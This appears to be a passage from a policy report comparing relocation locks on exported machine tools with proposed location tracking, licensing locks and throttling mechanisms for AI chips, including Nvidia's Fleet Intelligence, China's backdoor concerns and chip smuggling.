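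The point about secrecy is right but does not apply to every proposal. A lock that the maker announces, documents and lets outsiders test is not a secret backdoor, and the operating licences that Foster wants could work that way. Hackers would still be a danger. If one company held the keys to millions of chips, someone who stole the keys could shut down computing for hospitals, banks and everyone else using those chips. Nvidia also has a commercial reason for its position, since foreign customers would presumably be less willing to buy chips that an American company could turn off.

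Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia some power over a customer's business, because Nvidia can refuse future orders. But a neocloud that falls out with Nvidia keeps its existing chips and can go on renting them out.

### Adoption and cloud firms' reactions

The only adoption figure comes from Nvidia, whose November announcement cited "over 100,000" chips. Nvidia did not say how many customers or what share of its chips that represents. The figure is well below Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, although the units differ.

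Most of these customers probably signed up when the tool was still optional. Their sign-ups show that some operators will send Nvidia a lot of data in exchange for free monitoring, but not that they wanted anyone to verify their location. Early users included two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN. In Nvidia's launch post, Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praised the alerts and reports and said the tool needed little setup. He didn't mention location, and as a US company Lambda would not fall under the new requirement anyway.

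For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server seller with a regional office in Malaysia. BIS had just issued new rules on remote access to chips. According to Martin, the rules require companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Rudometkin called the latest measures "another hurdle" and worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

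Rudometkin objected to delay and to suspicion of honest customers. He did not complain about the tool's data collection, but the tool would not be collecting his data. The neoclouds that will have to run the agent, and the companies that rent from them, have said almost nothing in public.

Neoclouds have less reason to object to being located than a factory owner might. They usually advertise where their data centres are, because customers want chips nearby, and an export licence application has to name a destination. But some government and defence customers keep their sites secret, and for them a list of serial numbers and internet addresses on a supplier's servers would be a security problem.

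The objection to exposing workloads seems stronger, although few people have raised it. A neocloud's activity data shows how many of its chips are idle, which a competitor or a lender would want to know. Nvidia also markets its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, so some neoclouds would be giving this information to a rival. Tenants have even less say, since an AI company that rents 2,000 chips may never have agreed to let the chipmaker see when its training run started and stopped.

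Nvidia could remove most of this objection without weakening the location check. An auditor needs to know where each chip is, but doesn't need to know its temperature or what it is computing. The agent already lets operators turn individual components on and off. Nvidia called the data "customer managed and customizable" when the service was optional, but it has not said whether neoclouds may still switch off the activity data now that it requires the tool.

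### China's questions about backdoors

The strongest objection has come from China's government. In July 2025, the country's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained backdoors that the United States could use. Nvidia said they did not. According to Reuters, American calls for location verification had prompted the questioning, and software experts thought Nvidia could add this feature without making its chips less secure.

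The regulator acted months before Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, so it was reacting to what US law might one day require in the chips. It was also asking about more than location, since a backdoor could let an outsider read a customer's data or stop its computers. A government that depends on foreign chips has good reason to worry about both. An open agent that the customer installs addresses part of that concern, but a denial from Nvidia can't settle it, because the company must obey US law.

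China's choices about buying Nvidia chips are a poor measure of how much the tracking matters. In the week that Nvidia announced the tool, President Trump said he would allow exports to China of the H200, an older and less powerful chip than Blackwell. Foreign policy experts doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it. But Beijing wants those companies to buy Chinese chips, so it might have discouraged the purchases even if nobody in Washington had proposed a location check.

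The November requirement could start a new dispute. Read literally, it covers Chinese neoclouds, since they are "non-US". They would have to send an American company the serial numbers and internet addresses of any chips they bought legally, for audits by an American agency. Nvidia mentioned no exception for China. Beijing seems unlikely to accept the requirement, and Nvidia may end up applying it only in countries that smugglers route chips through.

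### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities have also tracked chips without telling the buyer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the authorities had hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers they thought likely to end up in China. The servers came from makers such as Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia or AMD chips. Some devices were in the packaging, and at least one shipment reportedly had them inside the servers.

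A hidden tracker can catch smugglers whom Fleet Intelligence would miss, because they can't switch off a device they don't know about. It also affects far fewer honest customers, since investigators track only particular shipments. But the method works less well as more people learn about it, and resellers had already learned to search for the devices.

The trackers make Nvidia's assurances harder to believe, even though they don't contradict them. Nvidia wrote in December 2025 that its GPUs contain no "hardware tracking technology". That can be true of the chip even if a government has put a tracker elsewhere in the same server. A buyer in Malaysia who found one couldn't easily tell whether the chipmaker, the server maker or an investigator had put it there, and might reasonably wonder what else had been hidden in the server. Nvidia can publish its own agent's code, but it can't promise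 that nobody has added anything to the server on its way to the customer.

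## Where AI chips resemble machine tools and where they differ

The machine-tool locks and the chip schemes split the four functions (detecting a move, disabling the equipment, reporting and releasing) in nearly opposite ways:

| Case | Detects a move | Disables | Reports by itself | Who holds the release | Data that leaves the site | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen and Mazak detectors | Yes | Yes | No | Maker or its dealer | What the owner tells the maker when asking for a code | Voluntary |
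| DMG Mori detector | Yes | Yes | No | Maker, after an employee's visit | Coordinates at each release | Voluntary |
| Haas motion sensor | Yes | Yes | No | Haas, through a dealer | Phone location, photographs, name and email at each release | Voluntary, but it helped Haas in a penalty case |
| Haas payment lock | No | Yes | No | Haas, though its dealers could get codes | None described | Voluntary |
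| Detectors under METI's rules | Yes | Yes | No | Maker | Customers' addresses, which exporters report under the 2025 licence | Rewarded; required for some stock sales |
| Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | Yes, by pings or periodic checks | No | Possibly, to BIS | Nobody, as nothing locks | Reply times or inventory records | Required, if it becomes law |
| Fleet Intelligence | Can indicate a change of country | No | Yes, to Nvidia | Nobody | Serial numbers, internet addresses, telemetry | Optional at first; now required of non-US neoclouds |
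| Hidden trackers | Yes | No | Yes, to investigators | Nobody | Location | Secret |
| Operating licences for chips (proposed) | No | Yes | No | Whoever holds the licensing keys | Licence requests | Not yet used for export control |

In the machine-tool rows, "voluntary" refers to the makers. Their customers got the lock with the machine.

In most of the table's cases, machine-tool locks disable a moved machine and report very little, while the chip schemes closest to being used report a move and leave the chip running.

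But the pattern fits the devices better than the controls around them. US officials once collected detailed data about exported machine tools without any lock. When BIS began licensing these machines, some users had to print out what a machine was doing while it ran, and the printouts went to BIS. Officials described this to William Reinsch and Emily Benson for *Digitizing Export Controls*, a 2021 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

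The devices differ because a maker can lock a lathe in transit far more easily than track it, while a working AI chip nearly always sits in a networked server, where reporting takes almost no extra effort.

### Who has made the comparison

Few writers on chip controls seem to have used machine-tool locks as a precedent. Reinsch and Benson came closest. They examined a system that combined a security chip, cloud software and identity checks to track an exported product, restrict it to approved users and let somebody switch it off remotely. Their most prominent example of a suitable product was machine tools, and they noted that some machine tools already had kill switches. They thought the system would also suit high-performance computers, but not finished semiconductors, because it "could not be embedded in microprocessors".

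That is a reason to reject the comparison, but only for one design. AI accelerators usually reach customers inside large servers, which are much like the high-performance computers that CSIS considered suitable. More recent proposals would also build the lock into the chip.

Later work has mostly drawn on other precedents. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites the 2021 paper in a note, but its own examples are iPhones, Google's data centres and anti-cheating hardware for video games. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares chips with uranium in an appendix. Ansari draws on nuclear inspections, as do Avellar and Grunewald.

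Uranium is a reasonable model for a treaty between governments, but a poor guide to how a paying customer reacts when a supplier keeps some control over a product. Machine tools are more useful for understanding that reaction.

In Export Compliance Daily's *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says*, Chris Miller of Tufts University predicted that governments would require GPS-like tracking on the machines that manufacture chips, because some makers no longer knew where theirs were after several resales. He thought the makers would be open to this, since they wanted to know who was buying from their customers. Komatsu gets this information when second-hand owners register for a password. Miller was describing what makers want, though, and buyers may see tracking differently.

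### What a lock on chips would add

James Petrie, the security researcher who told Transformer that Nvidia's chips already had the necessary key, has published two designs for a lock. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes one that runs in firmware and lets a chip work only with an up-to-date licence. This version could be ready relatively soon, but a skilled attacker might need to defeat only one component to bypass it.

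Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed spreading thousands of small security circuits across each new chip. Each circuit would control some essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and would work like this:

1. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
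3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's area. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) asked how a chip inside a computer could receive a remote shutdown command. A chip with these circuits wouldn't need one, because it would stop when its licence ran out.

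The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A smuggler has to unplug a server to ship it, so the chips would arrive locked, like a relocated lathe, even though they contain no motion sensor. An ordinary restart would also lock them. After a power cut, a legitimate data centre would need new licences for every chip before it could resume work.

A licence alone would not show where the chip was. If a neocloud in Johor secretly sold 200 chips to a broker in Shenzhen, the broker could send it the chips' random numbers over the internet, and the neocloud could request licences from Johor and send them back. To prevent this, the authority would have to check the chips' location before signing the licences. Several proposals would make a chip's operation depend on its location. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require new chips to prove their location securely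 in order to work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that if companies could deactivate chips that reached forbidden countries, they could keep selling to the countries that smugglers use as stopovers.

Some designs would slow a chip instead of stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 and cut its performance by up to 80 percent by restricting parts of its memory system. They wanted a way to restrain a misbehaving AI model, but a government could use the same mechanism on smuggled chips. With an 80 percent cut, five smuggled chips would do the work of one unrestricted chip. This approach resembles the forum suggestion that a moved milling machine should keep cutting at lower accuracy while its owner waits for a code.

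Citizen and Mazak could add a sensor to the next lathe they built, but putting similar locks in AI chips would take years. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and finds that locks built into chips are among the least mature. He cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chip designers started in December 2026, enough chips would have the controls sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

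### Would chip buyers accept a lock because machine-tool buyers did?

This argument holds only if machine-tool buyers really accepted their locks, chip buyers have no better alternatives than those buyers had, and a chip lock would cause users no more trouble than a machine-tool lock.

There is decent, though far from conclusive, evidence that machine-tool buyers accepted locks, at least in the sense of putting up with them. Citizen, Mazak and DMG Mori have fitted detectors for around two decades and are still major suppliers. But the owner of the NV5000 mills bought them without knowing about the lock, and no published sales figures compare locked machines with unlocked ones.

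AI chip buyers probably have fewer alternatives than machine tool buyers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, which includes machine tools. Some stages of chip production depend on a single company. A factory that disliked Mori Seiki's lock could have bought an unlocked German mill, but a company that wants the fastest AI chips has few alternatives to Nvidia.

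That should make chip buyers more tolerant. Reinsch and Benson's interviewees thought customers might accept tracking only if they had no choice and no foreign rival sold an equivalent product without it. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had apparently decided to accept an invasive surveillance tool in exchange for more production capacity.

Export licences can push buyers the same way. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department normally approve sales of chips with secure location checks to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and normally refuse sales of chips without them. A buyer in Hanoi would then have to choose between a monitored chip and no chip, and would probably take the monitored one. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, in 2025 BIS made one type of authorisation depend on whether the buyer could show that chips had stayed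 in the intended country, but announced in May that year that it was withdrawing the wider rule.

The main objection is that buyers may soon have more alternatives. Reinsch and Benson recall that overly strict US export rules helped foreign makers of night-vision goggles to expand. A lock on American chips would give Huawei a similar sales argument, and China's government would be glad to help the company. A mandate covering every American chip designer would stop AMD from selling unlocked chips to Nvidia's unhappy customers, but it couldn't cover Huawei. Buyers may therefore tolerate the lock only as long as American chips are clearly better.

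European customers' objections are another reason for doubt. Companies told CSIS that European firms typically insisted on having tracking technology disabled because they feared it could give the US National Security Agency access. These buyers were in friendly countries and objected even to tracking alone. A Japanese maker's lock didn't raise quite the same fear, though some owners wrongly blamed it on American law.

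Whether a chip lock would be more trouble depends on what triggers it. Chips in a data centre rarely move. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about five of them (0.45 percent) a year. At that rate, a neocloud with 10,000 chips would need about 45 releases a year if the lock reacted only to replacement. It could easily manage that if each release took a day, as the Haas check typically does.

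A licence that expires is closer to Haas's payment lock, because it can stop a chip that has never moved. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, so that operators have time to deal with a network failure. Even so, the operator would depend on the licensing authority throughout the chip's life, whereas the owner of a stationary lathe doesn't have to contact the maker to keep it unlocked.

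Downtime would also cost more for AI chips than for machine tools. At a hypothetical $3 an hour per chip, a company that rents out 2,000 chips would lose $144,000 each day they stood idle. AI chips also lose value quickly. A month-long wait like the NV5000 owner's would take up about 1.7 percent of a chip's life if the chip lasts five years, compared with about 0.4 percent of a machine tool's life if the tool lasts twenty.

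Fleet Intelligence can't stop a chip from working, so operators' willingness to enrol over 100,000 chips in it is weak evidence of how they would react to a lock.

### Is a lock worth having if smugglers can avoid it?

There is no published case of a relocation detector keeping a particular machine out of a weapons programme, so the argument here rests more on reasoning than on results. Evading a lock takes time and money, which should discourage some smugglers and delay others. The lock is worthwhile if these benefits outweigh the harm to honest owners.

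Avellar and Grunewald apply this standard to chip checks, and consider the checks useful if they make evasion more expensive. Reinsch and Benson expected attackers to defeat their package eventually, and called its use "a game of delay, not denial". *Superintelligence Strategy* claims only that chip locks and related measures would reduce the number of working smuggled chips.

The most important difference between machine tools and AI chips is probably the number of units needed. A weapons workshop may need only five good lathes, while O'Gara and colleagues note that leading AI developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s for their largest systems. Suppose defeating a lock costs $2,000 per unit in skilled labour and ruined parts. Unlocking five lathes would cost $10,000, which would hardly matter to a weapons programme, but unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $200 million. That is a serious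 obstacle, though it would add less than 7 percent to the price of the hardware at $30,000 a chip.

This advantage disappears if one trick works on every chip. Someone who finds a flaw in the firmware can exploit it on 100,000 chips for almost nothing. Petrie's second design is meant to prevent this by forcing an attacker to disable thousands of circuits on each chip without damaging the logic beside them. The circuits also store no secret worth extracting. But a thief who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences for all the chips it covered. Petrie would therefore divide control of the key among several parties and use different keys for different batches.

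A hostile state also has more expertise and equipment for defeating a lock than a broker does. Russian arms plants hired outside firms to maintain their foreign machine tools, and China has chip designers and laboratories that could study a lock for years. Petrie designed his circuits mainly to resist a secret, non-state project with a billion-dollar budget, and treats an attack by a government as a harder case. Location checks may be easier to defeat, because someone might extract a chip's signing key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead of relying on the key, and reports up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

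Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't need a perfect lock and only has to show that somebody has tampered with it, as seals do for nuclear inspectors. That makes sense where inspectors can visit. If a chip is already in a closed laboratory in China, evidence of tampering is useless because inspectors won't be allowed to see it, whereas the laboratory would still have to break a lock.

Chips are also smaller than machine tools, which mostly helps smugglers. Chips fit in a shoe box, while the most advanced chipmaking machines need 13 truck-sized containers (The Republic of Agora, 2024). A machine tool is somewhere in between. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* identifies 11 smuggling tactics, from the initial purchase to transshipment. Pings can't detect any of them while a chip is in transit, because the chip has to be running and connected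 to reply. A lock doesn't depend on how the chip travelled, since it takes effect when somebody switches the chip on.

Chips' small size also makes them easier to inspect than machine tools, which are too large to mail in. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials ask an owner to send a specific, randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A company that had sold the chip to China would struggle to get it back in time.

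Inspectors can be fooled in ways that would not defeat a lock. In the 2026 Super Micro case, prosecutors alleged that smugglers sent real servers to China and filled a site with non-working copies bearing serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If the servers had required operating licences, the copies might still have fooled the inspector, but the real servers would not have run without a licence.

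Machine-tool makers have leverage besides the lock, because their customers need parts, repairs and calibration. Nvidia claims similar leverage over chips. According to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026), the company called diversion to China "a losing proposition" because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems. But The Republic of Agora describes chips as needing little or no support after sale, and smugglers' customers evidently still find them worth buying. If withholding service does little to deter these buyers, a lock would add more to chip controls than it does to machine-tool controls.

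Even a good lock can't undo work that a chip has already finished. A model trained on smuggled chips is a file that its owner can copy and run elsewhere after the chips stop. A weapons factory whose lathe locks also keeps the parts it has made, but it can't copy them. A location-based lock also wouldn't affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips stay where they are.

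A failure could also harm many more honest users with AI chips than with machine tools. A faulty detector stops one machine, whereas a failure at a licensing authority could stop every chip whose allowance had run out. If an attacker destroyed all copies of the authority's keys, those chips would never work again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, which should make this very unlikely. Still, machine-tool makers have never had to plan for a failure that could stop a large part of an industry in the same week.

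### Did collecting little data make the locks acceptable?

Machine-tool locks collect little data, at least between releases. Their acceptance suggests that chip checks should collect equally little only if buyers knew how little data the locks collected and this affected whether they accepted them.

There is little sign of either. Many people who discussed the NV5000 mills online believed that the mills contained GPS, and Moody reported this as fact, but the complaints were mostly about control and delay. If a lack of data collection had reassured buyers, some would presumably have mentioned it.

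The old BIS licences are a stronger counterexample. Besides the printouts, the government let some users send quarterly reports of what their equipment had been making. These reports revealed far more about a factory than an unlock code does, and customers agreed to them because they wanted the machines. Those customers were a small group buying highly sensitive equipment, and nobody knows how many others bought elsewhere, but their experience suggests that buyers will give up a lot of information for a good enough product.

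Some buyers may want to share data. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that many companies in countries under suspicion would like a reliable way to prove that they are complying with their export licences. For an honest neocloud in Malaysia, a signed location record could be the easiest way to get the next shipment approved.

Chip buyers still have good reason to care what data leaves the building, since Fleet Intelligence's activity data could expose a tenant's training runs. If buyers object to the November 2026 requirement, they may well object more to sharing that data than to the location check.

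A lock wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. Petrie estimates that his circuits would need to send out about 10 kilobytes for each licence request. Even that small amount may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection, who would want to be sure that nobody had hidden anything else in it. The licensing authority also needs information on which to base its decision. A ping is enough if it only checks where a chip is, but to check what the chip is doing, it would need much the same data as a monitoring tool.
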